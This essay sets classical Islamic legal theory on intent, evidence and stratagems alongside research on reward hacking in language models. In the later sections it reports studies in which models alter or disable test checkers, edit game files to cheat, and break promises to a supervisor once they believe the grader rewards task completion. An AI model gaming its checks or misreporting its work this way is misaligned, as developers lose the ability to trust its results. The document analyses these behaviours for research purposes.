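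*Al-Turuq al-hukmiyya* has many examples of this kind. A man runs down the street with one turban on his head and another in his hand, and a bareheaded man runs after him. The law ordinarily presumes that people own what they are holding, but Ibn al-Qayyim thought it absurd to apply that presumption here. He was equally skeptical of a wife who claims that her husband has never supported her in all their years together, because her food must have come from somewhere, even though the husband may be unable to prove each payment.

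Some signs are weaker than this. In a study of the book, Al-Subayyil (2018) finds three grades of sign. A judge should rule on a strong sign, ignore a weak one, and look for more evidence if the sign falls in between. For instance, an inscription describing a house as a charitable endowment outweighs the mere fact that someone lives there, but trustworthy witnesses who can explain how the occupant came to own the house outweigh the inscription.

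Opponents cited a hadith in which a man told the Prophet that his wife had borne a black son. The Prophet asked about his camels. The man said they were red, with some ash-coloured ones among them, and supposed that these took after an ancestor. The Prophet said that perhaps his son did too. Opponents took this to show that signs are not proof. Al-Subayyil relates the reply that this particular sign, the son's colour, was weak because it had an innocent explanation.

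A more troubling objection came from al-Qarafi (d. 1285), a Maliki jurist. He conceded that a plaintiff who weeps and complains repeatedly about an opponent known for his wickedness is usually telling the truth, but held that the law still forbids the judge to rule for him on that basis. In al-Qarafi's view, the judge is not to blame if a rightful claim fails for lack of proof. Ibn al-Qayyim thought the judge was to blame, and warned that a judge who neglects signs will let many people lose their rights. He also warned that a judge who relies on them too freely will commit injustice.

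Ibn al-Qayyim accepted signs as proof even in cases involving the fixed punishments (*hudud*), the penalties that scripture sets for a few offences, such as amputation for theft. Most jurists would not let signs establish these offences or justify retaliation for murder. Ibn al-Qayyim considered stolen goods in a suspect's possession better evidence than witnesses or a confession, since both of those are reports and may be false. He cited the caliph 'Umar, who ordered the stoning of a pregnant woman with neither husband nor master, and who punished people for drinking on the evidence of wine on their breath. He also discusses acting on strong suspicion in such cases in *Ighathat al-lahfan*. Al-Subayyil reads him as allowing signs to prove murder as well, but notes that another modern scholar could find no explicit statement of this.

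These examples mostly concern what someone did, which is easier to infer than why they did it. Pregnancy shows that a woman has had intercourse, but she may have been raped. Goods in a man's bag do not show whether he stole them or bought them from the thief. Inferring the aim from the act is a further step, and the examples of the turban and the wine give little guidance on how to take it.

Ibn al-Qayyim held that a judge may not rule on something he alone knows, even if he is certain of it, because nobody could then tell an honest judgment from a corrupt one. Al-Subayyil infers that a hunch cannot be enough either, even though Ibn al-Qayyim admired judges who were good at reading people.

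*Signs as Evidence* (Johansen 2002) reports that, under the new approach to proof, Ibn Taymiyya, Ibn al-Qayyim and the later Maliki judge Ibn Farhun also defined court procedure in a way that legalised judicial torture. It leaves open whether this was connected with the same development in Europe during the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Ibn al-Qayyim relied on a report that the Prophet had the Companion al-Zubayr use force on a man who was concealing a treasure. The man claimed that the money was gone, and the Prophet answered that there had been too much to spend in so little time. Ibn al-Qayyim counted the size of the treasure and the shortness of the time as two very strong signs. On his own account of speech under duress, a tortured man's words alone would be worthless as evidence, but if the man reveals where he has buried something, finding it there supports what he said.

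### Words without a will behind them

Courts usually take clear words at face value. Mohammad and Jan (2024), in *Intention to Create Legal Relations in Islamic Law of Contracts*, describe the parties' inner intent as the foundation of a contract, but add that judges sometimes infer it from express words and admit contrary evidence only in specific areas of law. Some people, however, do not intend what their words say. Ibn al-Qayyim sorts these speakers in *I'lam al-muwaqqi'in* by whether they intended to utter the words, understood them, and intended their meaning.

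| Speaker | What is missing | Legal effect, according to Ibn al-Qayyim |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | Any choice to speak | None |
| Man too drunk to know what he is saying | Awareness of his words | None |
| Man under threat | A free decision, since he speaks to escape harm | None |
| Man repeating a formula he does not understand | Knowledge of the meaning | None |
| Jester | Any wish for the legal effect | Marriage, divorce and taking back a wife all bind him |

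Jurists agreed that words spoken in sleep do not count, but they disagreed about words spoken while drunk. Most Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i jurists enforced a divorce pronounced by a man who had chosen to get drunk, because he had brought his condition on himself and they saw no reason to excuse him. Ibn al-Qayyim replied that the law already punishes drinking with flogging and does not use divorce as a punishment. He could also cite 'Uthman, who held that neither a madman nor a drunk can divorce his wife. Ibn al-Qayyim's argument seems better, since the man's choice to get drunk is a reason to punish him but not evidence that he meant to divorce his wife.

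Ibn al-Qayyim wrote a short treatise on divorce in anger. A man who is annoyed knows what he is saying, and his divorce counts. A man so enraged that he does not know what he is saying is like a madman, and his divorce does not count. The difficult case is the husband who knows what he is saying but says it because anger has driven him to. Ibn al-Qayyim argued that this divorce should not count either.

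The Hanafis disagreed with the other three schools about coercion. They distinguished choice from willingness. A man who sells his house at knifepoint has chosen the sale as the lesser evil, but he is not willing to part with the house. Mohammad and Jan explain that in Hanafi law such a contract is voidable, so he can undo it once he is safe. A divorce cannot be undone this way, so the Hanafis concluded that a coerced divorce takes effect. The other schools thought that a man who says "I divorce you" to save his life has not divorced his wife.

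If a Persian speaker's wife teaches him the Arabic for "you are divorced" and tells him it is a compliment, he may repeat it to her without understanding it. Under the seventeenth-century Hanafi manual *al-Durr al-mukhtar*, a court would enforce the divorce, although the couple would remain married before God. A judge who accepted ignorance as an excuse would have to decide how much Arabic every such husband knew. Ibn al-Qayyim's claim that no leading jurist would give the man's words any effect is therefore too strong.

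A speaker may also understand a word and mean something else by it. One woman asked her husband to compare her to something. He said that she was like a gazelle, then like a dove, but she insisted that he call her *khaliyya taliq*. The phrase describes a she-camel let loose from her tether, but it also sounds like a declaration of divorce. He said it, and the matter came before 'Umar, who told him to take her by the hand, because she was his wife. The conversation made it clear that he had meant the comparison to a camel.

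The hadith about jest does not cover the sleeper, because a jester chooses his words. Al-Tirmidhi accepted the report, though other critics considered one of its transmitters weak. The schools generally applied it, but disagreed about jokes in trade. Hanafi and most Hanbali jurists would not hold a man to a sale he had made in jest, while Shafi'i jurists were divided. Ibn al-Qayyim treated sales differently from marriage and divorce because marriage and divorce involve God's rights, which people may not joke about, whereas they may do as they like with their own property. There is also a practical reason to enforce a divorce spoken in jest, since otherwise any husband who regretted a divorce could say he had been joking.

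### When words count as an admission

The marriage formula creates a marriage, while an admission reports a fact and can be true or false. The Hanafis relied on this distinction when they enforced a divorce that a man pronounced under threat, but gave no effect to his admission, under the same threat, that he had divorced his wife the year before. The threat gave him a reason to lie, so his admission was poor evidence of the earlier divorce. Because an admission only reports a fact, the rule about jest does not make a joking confession true.

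The hadith about Ma'iz, who confessed adultery to the Prophet, shows how carefully a judge might test a confession. In the various versions, the Prophet turns away from him several times, asks whether he is mad, and has someone smell his breath for wine. He also suggests that Ma'iz may only have kissed the woman, and asks whether he knows what adultery is, which Ma'iz describes correctly.

An admission therefore counts when the speaker understands the words, means them, and is not merely reciting them. A clerk who reads aloud a debtor's letter saying "I owe Zayd a hundred dirhams" understands the words but has not admitted a debt, because he is only reciting them. If he then says that he himself owes Zayd a hundred dirhams, and means it, he has made an admission.

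A man who confesses may still be wrong or lying. Ibn al-Qayyim tells of a man whom the night watch found in a ruin, standing over a dying man and holding a bloody knife. He confessed to the caliph 'Ali, who ordered his execution. Before the execution, another man ran up and said that he was the killer. The first man was a butcher who had just slaughtered a cow. He had confessed because he was sure that nobody would believe he was innocent, given how things looked.

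## Whether gradient descent can aim at an evasion

A judge who suspects an evasion knows whom to question. With reward hacking this is less clear, because the coding model alters the tests, but gradient descent makes it do so more and more often. If gradient descent could aim at an evasion, the process would contain an evasive purpose even if the model itself only reacted. Whether gradient descent can do so depends on what it calculates.

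### How an exploit spreads

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, *J*, by changing the model's weights, θ. The standard rule for doing this is the policy gradient, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, gives as follows:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) ]

Here *x* is the task, *y* is the model's response, *r* is the reward, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy assigns to that response. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many attempts. For each attempt, the procedure works out which change to the weights would make that attempt more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

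In the coding example, an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and altering the tests always produces a pass. Suppose training can adjust only one number, the log-odds of altering the tests, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of altering them. A small increase in this number raises the log-probability of altering the tests by 1 − *p* times the increase and lowers the log-probability of an honest attempt by *p* times the increase.

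Before training, 10 attempts in 1,000 alter the tests, and each of them pushes the log-odds up by 0.99. Another 396 attempts pass honestly, and each pushes the log-odds down by 0.01. The remaining 594 fail, earn nothing and have no effect. The total push is 9.9 − 3.96 = 5.94, or 0.00594 per attempt. For any value of *p*, the expected gradient is:

*p*(1 − *p*) × 1 − (1 − *p*)*p* × 0.4 = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 0.4)

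The procedure multiplies this by a step size and adds the result to the log-odds. A step size of 100 keeps the example short.

| Updates | Attempts that alter the tests | Average reward | Programs fixed per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 396 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.41 | 393 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.43 | 380 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.69 | 209 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 0 |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) derives the same expression for a policy that keeps a separate score for each action. Each update then moves both scores, in opposite directions, so the log-odds change twice as fast. The paper also proves that with exact gradients such a policy converges on the action with the highest reward, which here is altering the tests.

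The exploit spreads slowly at first because training can only reinforce what the model already does. If the model had begun by altering the tests in one attempt in 1,000, it would have needed about twenty updates instead of four. If it had never altered them, *p* and the gradient would both be zero, and the exploit would never appear.

### Selection without an aim

The update uses the model's actions, their scores, and the way the weights affect the actions' probabilities. It includes no information about why the developers want the tests to pass, and no representation of a rule that someone might evade. The instruction to fix the program is part of the task, so it can affect what the model does, but the update doesn't include a check on whether the model followed it. A pass from fixing the program and a pass from altering the test both enter the calculation as 1. *Probe with Participation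 Trophies* used rewards that had nothing to do with whether a response was correct, and the procedure ran in the same way.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of the coding example. A model receives some numbers and a target, and must write a sum that reaches the target using each number once. It can also edit the file that checks its answer. The researchers rewarded models for passing the check and for correct formatting. They also recorded whether the sum was right, but didn't use that record in training.

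Only two of the first eight models learned to cheat, although all eight could edit the files throughout. The other six got better at arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent aims at a high score by any available means. A person with that aim who knew the checking file could be edited would have tried editing it, but gradient descent can only reinforce such an edit after the model makes one.

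The researchers then gave the models that had not cheated about 15,600 worked solutions to copy before reinforcement learning. The solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it was stuck. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the check, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. Several models then began to exploit the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems when set to always give its most likely answer. Smaller models in a further test began cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples were cheats, much as the formula would suggest. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing the examples, so the starting frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

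The same reward also reinforced different ways of cheating in the two models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, disabled the check. A smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach.

Teaching a model good conduct beforehand does not change what the gradient update responds to. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on versions of gpt-oss-20b that had first learned to follow assigned rules or hold certain values. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks and evaluated them on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking.

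This looks like selection. When birds eat the pale moths on sooty trees, the surviving moths that breed are darker, though no bird is trying to darken them. But gradient descent is more systematic than the birds, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer, so one could say that it aims at reward.

Even so, a high score is a permitted result, since the developers asked for one. The customer who sells back the cloth, by contrast, wants a loan at interest, which the law forbids. To aim at an evasion, gradient descent would have to treat a score earned by a trick differently from one earned by a repair, and it cannot distinguish the two. If altering the tests earned 0 instead of 1, the last factor in the formula would be 0 − 0.4, and the same procedure would train the exploit away.

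### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward determines how a model's weights change after an attempt, and so strengthens some of the patterns of computation that produce the model's behaviour. In Turner's word, reward "chisels" these patterns into the network. The model does not receive the reward and enjoy it, as a dog enjoys a biscuit for sitting, so on Turner's account we should not assume that training makes the model want reward.

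Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its own network. The robot has learned to clear up rubbish, and pressing the button would make it less inclined to do that and more inclined to press buttons, so it has no obvious reason to press it.

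Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it will produce models that seek reward. By the same reasoning, people should aim for reproductive success, because evolution selected for it, and they generally don't. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

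The argument has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. It concerns model-free methods, in which an agent learns by trial and error without an explicit model of its surroundings. The writer Gwern disputes how far it extends. According to the summary in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern holds that a broad range of algorithms do optimize for reward. Turner also left open what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model was trained on text about tests, grades and rewards, so it may already produce thoughts about them that further training could strengthen.

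Recent experiments suggest that this can happen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward without a concept of reward, so they tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores it. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

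The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The documents described what the grader and the leaders preferred but never showed a model obeying either, so the models were not simply imitating what they had read.

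The same method was also used on gpt-oss-120b, which another group had trained on coding tasks until it learned to modify the tests. Swapping which coding style the grader was said to prefer shifted the model's own style by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

These results count against the claim that training never makes a model try to satisfy its grader. They don't undermine Turner's more basic point, since the researchers had to test each model to find out whether it did. The evidence of an increase during ordinary training also comes from a single run, and learning from the documents may have changed the models in other ways. In any case, whatever these models have learned to pursue is in the models. The formula that trained them doesn't take into account what the grader or the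 developers want.

### How blind training can produce a model that searches

Gradient descent has no foresight, but it can produce something that has it. Evolution has no foresight either, and it produced people, who can plan and work out what to do in situations that none of their ancestors met. Plants, by contrast, mostly follow fixed responses that evolution has tuned.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might go the same way. Think of the work of finding good behaviour as repeatedly halving the set of possible policies. Training can do a certain number of these halvings, *P*. It can spend them all on tuning responses to particular tasks, or spend some on building a search routine that does *x* halvings of its own whenever the model meets a task. If the routine costs *f*(*x*) to build and there are *N* quite different tasks, each task gets:

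(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose training can do 1,000 halvings, and building a routine that does 10 per task uses up 400 of them. With 10 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 100 halvings, while building the routine gives 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 tasks, tuning alone gives each task 10, while building the routine gives 6 + 10 = 16. So the routine is worth building for 100 tasks but not for 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it explains why varied tasks should favour models that search.

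A search routine can also be more compact than the behaviour it replaces. A general method for solving mazes, for example, may take less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. But gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can reach such a routine only if partial versions already improve performance. This is a real obstacle, and Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

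Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, have since found planning in a fairly small network. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game and had learned by trial and error. The researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal activity and could use them to predict which way it would later push the boxes. They saw it drop a blocked direct route and construct a longer one, extending plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They could also steer the agent's behavior by changing the plan inside the network.

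This confirms much of what Hubinger and colleagues had argued in theory. Their definition of an optimizer is a little stricter, since it requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The Sokoban researchers looked for an agent that forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. An agent could perhaps do this without explicitly representing its objective.

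*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to less general agents.

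We cannot infer from any of this what a searching model will search for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. The goal of a coding model that alters tests is similarly unclear. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that different motives can earn the maximum reward. A model might seek the reward itself, behave well in training to gain influence later, or have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing whatever tests are present. Gradient descent has no basis for selecting one of these over another if they lead to the same actions, although some may be easier for it to reach.

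### Intent without planning

So far, the case against gradient descent having an aim has rested on its lack of foresight. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, deny that intent requires foresight. They compare a model-free agent to what psychologists call System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thought, though they warn that psychologists dispute this division of the mind. An experienced driver signals before turning without deliberating, and we still say the driver meant to signal.

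Ashton and Franklin take a legal definition of intention from the philosopher R. A. Duff. On Duff's account, someone acts intending a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Planning is not one of the conditions. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent rewarded for a result could be said to want it. If training has made an act more likely because it led to that result, the agent arguably meets the other two conditions as well. A model that alters tests out of habit would then intend the tests to pass.

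They have doubts about this themselves. A model-free agent, which has no model of the world, cannot predict what its act will do, and they concede that they may be "stretching belief too far". They also consider automatism, the legal defence of people who act without awareness, such as sleepwalkers. If model-free agents are like sleepwalkers, perhaps such agents cannot intend anything. They suggest that a model-free agent may be intentional only when considered together with its training environment, where it learned the link between the act and its result.

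The appeal to habit helps them less than it seems to, because the account they rely on, by the philosopher Schlosser, requires that the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if years ago. A man who has been a *tahlil* husband a dozen times might go through the next wedding without thinking about it, and Ibn Taymiyya would presumably still void the marriage, because the habit began with an aim. The coding model's habit began instead with 10 attempts in 1,000 that happened to score well.

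Ibn Taymiyya's rule also requires the aim and the choice of the transaction to belong to the same party. The agent's supposed desire is the reward function, but that belongs to the training set-up. The developers wrote it because they wanted working programs, and the policy runs without it once training ends.

Ashton and Franklin could reply that the agent and its training are more like one man and his past than like two parties. This is their best answer, since a man's past is relevant to what he intends now. But a man can also learn words from his past without intending what they mean, like the Persian speaker who repeats his wife's Arabic. Suppose she taught him the words in order to be divorced. Between them, they have the knowledge, the aim and the words, but he still has not intended a divorce. The case for intention is weaker still for the coding model, because it was trained by a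 formula with no aim of its own.

Their doubt about belief is now easier to answer. The proofs about world models suggest that a sufficiently general agent has learned what its actions lead to, and the Sokoban network used such predictions to choose its moves. But such agents do more than react, so they do not show that an agent can intend a result without foreseeing anything. The doubt remains as strong as before for a policy that merely reacts.

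The training environment therefore gives Ashton and Franklin's argument too little support. If a model alters the tests because of what it expects that to achieve, the aim is the model's own, and its training is mainly evidence of how it acquired that aim. If it has no such expectations, its training explains why it alters the tests but doesn't show that anyone meant to evade the task.

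## Whether a trained model can intend an exploit

To tell whether a particular model alters the tests because of what it expects that to achieve, we need a definition of intention that applies to machines and a way to check for it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer both in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They define an intention by the reason an agent acts, which is also what Ibn Taymiyya wanted to know about the *tahlil* husband.

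### Acting for a reason

Alice waters her plants, and they grow. Ward and colleagues infer that she waters them to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. More generally, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

This separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire for the money even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers call intent in this sense direct intent. A wider notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that are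 almost certain to follow, so it includes the destruction of the car.

An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans and work the espresso machine. If the beans were already in the machine, the robot would skip getting them, so it intends that step as a means to the coffee.

An agent may also have several reasons for one action. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her tax bill. Each benefit is worth 5 to her and giving costs her 4, so she gains 11 overall. If two of the benefits were guaranteed without a gift, keeping her money would be worth only 10, and she would still give. Guaranteeing all three, worth 15, removes her reason to give, so she intends all three. But her gift also signs her up for a newsletter, and guaranteeing the newsletter along with the three benefits would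 also remove her reason to give. Ward and colleagues therefore require the set of outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no subset of it would be enough to remove her reason, and this excludes the newsletter.

In symbols, the main condition is:

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* fixed in *W*]

Here *U* is the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is an alternative policy. The left side is the average utility under π. The right side is the average utility under π̂ if, in the situations *W*, the outcomes *Y* were the same as they would have been under π. Both *Y* and *W* have to be minimal.

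The restriction to certain situations fixes a fault in an earlier definition. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) identified the variables an agent wants to influence by asking whether it would still act if an outcome were fixed. They then held that the agent intends whichever possible value of the variable is best for it. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video recommendation algorithm that benefits when people watch. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but has nothing to do with its recommendations. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the sleepers' viewing, not the viewing it causes. The newer definition leaves the sleepers out of *W*, because guaranteeing their viewing would change nothing.

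Under both definitions, what someone intends also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. For a coding model that alters tests, the obvious alternative is to make an honest attempt to fix the code.

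### Inferring an intention from behaviour

The condition refers to the agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody can read directly from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer changes the world so that the outcome is guaranteed and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree when the agent would choose a best policy after every such change and would give up the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

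They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so the agent had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The two agents would have looked alike on the original levels.

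Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another exchange, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. Once the user said an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to call for help.

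The method gave a wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the new sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The test can't easily distinguish these because the new sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive. A version that named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would help separate the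 two effects. Such tests on language models have this problem in general, because changing the prompt to change the situation may also change what the model notices or believes.

### What the coding model would intend

In the running example, altering the tests always earns a score of 1, while an honest attempt averages 0.4. Suppose the model cares only about its score. We can then guarantee various outcomes of the alteration and see how an honest attempt would do.

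| Outcome guaranteed under an honest attempt | Average score of the honest attempt | Does the model intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | |
| Tests pass | 1 | Yes |
| Tests altered | 1 | Yes |
| Instruction broken | 0.4 | No |

If the tests are certain to pass, an honest attempt scores 1 and the model has no reason to cheat. The same is true if a colleague has already altered the tests, so the model intends the alteration as a means. It does not intend to break the developers' instruction to fix the program. If the developers were going to count the instruction as broken whatever the model did, and this did not affect the score, an honest attempt would still score only 0.4, so the model would still alter the tests.

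This last result depends on treating the alteration and the breach as separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this choice matters with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the person cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. It is easier to imagine altering a test without breaking an instruction, since developers sometimes ask for a test to be changed. Separate variables therefore seem fair here, but a defendant could avoid many charges by splitting his acts into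 enough variables.

The definition also has an odd consequence. For the 40% of programs that the model would have repaired honestly, the tests would have passed anyway, so by this definition the model did not intentionally cause those passes by altering the tests. That is reasonable as a statement about causes, but the model altered the tests for the same purpose each time. Similarly, a *tahlil* husband who marries a woman so that she can return to her first husband has that purpose even if, because of a mistake about the earlier divorces, she was already free to return.

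None of this establishes that a real model cares about its score. To find out, developers could give the model a project whose tests someone has already changed to accept anything. A model trying to pass would have no reason to alter the tests further, but one with a habit of editing test files might edit them anyway, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

### A breach that nobody wants

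The *tahlil* husband can make much the same argument as a defender of the model, who might say that it aimed for a pass and that disobedience was only a by-product.

Suppose he wants only to free the woman to return to her first husband. If she were already free, he would not marry her, so he intends her freedom to return. He would also not marry her if another man had already married and divorced her for that purpose, so he intends the marriage and the divorce as means. Now suppose that *tahlil* had become so common that husbands no longer feared a third divorce. The law would then fail to restrain divorce whatever he did. But the woman would still need a second husband and he would still marry her, so he does not intend to defeat the law.

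Ibn Taymiyya nevertheless held his marriage void. The customer who sells back the cloth does not want to break the law either, and would presumably be happy to get the money lawfully on the same terms. The rule therefore cannot require a person to intend the breach itself, because it would then miss nearly every stratagem the jurists argued about.

Intending the result is not enough to make an act an evasion either. A woman may lawfully return to her first husband after a real marriage to another man happens to end, and the developers want the tests to pass if the program works. A model might repair programs only because that makes the tests pass. If the tests were guaranteed to pass, it would leave the program alone, so the repair is merely a means for it too. Yet nobody would call an honest repair an evasion, just as nobody would say a cook evades his duties if he makes dinner only for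 the wages.

The rule must therefore concern both the result and how the person plans to get it. The *tahlil* husband plans a marriage whose purpose is to end promptly, which is incompatible with what marriage is for. Similarly, the coding model that cares only about its score plans to make the tests accept anything, which defeats their purpose. It intends both to alter the tests and to pass them, so it meets this part of the rule even though it is indifferent to the breach.

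The model also doesn't need to know that anyone would object. Ibn Taymiyya's ruling covers even the husband who believes he is helping a separated couple. The model must, however, understand what it is doing to the tests. A model that changes an expected answer because it believes the answer is a misprint is trying to make the test correct, so it should leave correct tests alone. A model that aims only to pass would change those just as readily.

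### Raising the price of playing fair

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues changed the incentives models faced to try to find out why they cheat. They studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Each model played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, needing four in a row to win, against a program that moved first and played perfectly. The first player can always win this game, so the model could not expect to win fairly on its own. It could cheat, for example by editing the file that recorded the board.

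The models earned 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a draw or a loss. They could also get help honestly by asking for the best next move, but each hint deducted points, and the researchers varied how many. If a hint deducted 7 points, a win after one hint would leave 3 points. If it deducted 11, the win would leave −1, the same as losing without a hint. Each model first read the game's code and lost a practice game, so that it had a chance to notice the exploits and learn how strong its opponent was.

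The researchers ran each model 20 times at each point penalty for taking a hint, and compared how often it asked for a hint with how often it tried to cheat. As the penalty rose, all three models shifted fairly steadily from hints to cheating, and at 11 points they almost never took a hint. GPT-5 was the most inclined to take hints and Gemini 3 Pro the most inclined to cheat. The order was the same in chess.

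This is evidence against a simple habit, because cheating triggered just by the sight of an editable file should not have depended on the penalty for taking a hint. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of gpt-oss, often took hints even when the penalty was 11 points, so their choices are much weaker evidence about their goals.

But the stronger models were not only maximizing points either. A successful cheat is worth 10 points and a win after a hint is worth less, so a model that cared only about points should always have cheated. Kroiz and colleagues suggest that some bias against cheating may have competed with the desire for points, but they do not claim to have identified the models' motives. This complicates the table for the coding model, which assumed that only the score mattered to that model.

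Some results are harder to explain as the model weighing tradeoffs. The researchers restarted several of o3's games from just before and just after particular actions, 20 times each, to see which actions changed what it did later. When o3 tried to read the hidden code of the opponent or the hint system, it became more likely to cheat, even though the attempt failed, gave it no useful information, and changed neither the price of a hint nor the position on the board. The researchers could not explain this, and found no such pattern in GPT-5.

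GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one against a weak opponent. When the models were only told they had won or lost, the difference mostly disappeared for o3 and shrank for GPT-5.

The most serious rival explanation is that the rules were unclear. The researchers ran GPT-5 200 times from the same point, after it had lost the practice game, and it cheated in 43 runs. Summaries of its reasoning often included the point that an exploit might violate the spirit of the game but that no rule forbade it. Some included the idea that the game was a puzzle and the exploit was its intended solution. GPT-5's reasoning also included ethical concerns, but the researchers found no sign that these made it cheat less. Among runs in which it considered an exploit, the cheating rates with and without such concerns differed by about 3%, well within chance, though the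 sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

If GPT-5 took the game for a puzzle, it was more like someone answering a riddle than evading a law. To tell which it was doing, researchers need a case in which the instruction is clear.

### A hint about the reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such a case. The user tells the model to produce either an odd or an even number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that the opposite choice will earn the reward. The experimenters counted how often the model followed this hint. They compared the released o3 with early and late versions saved during its reinforcement learning, before safety training.

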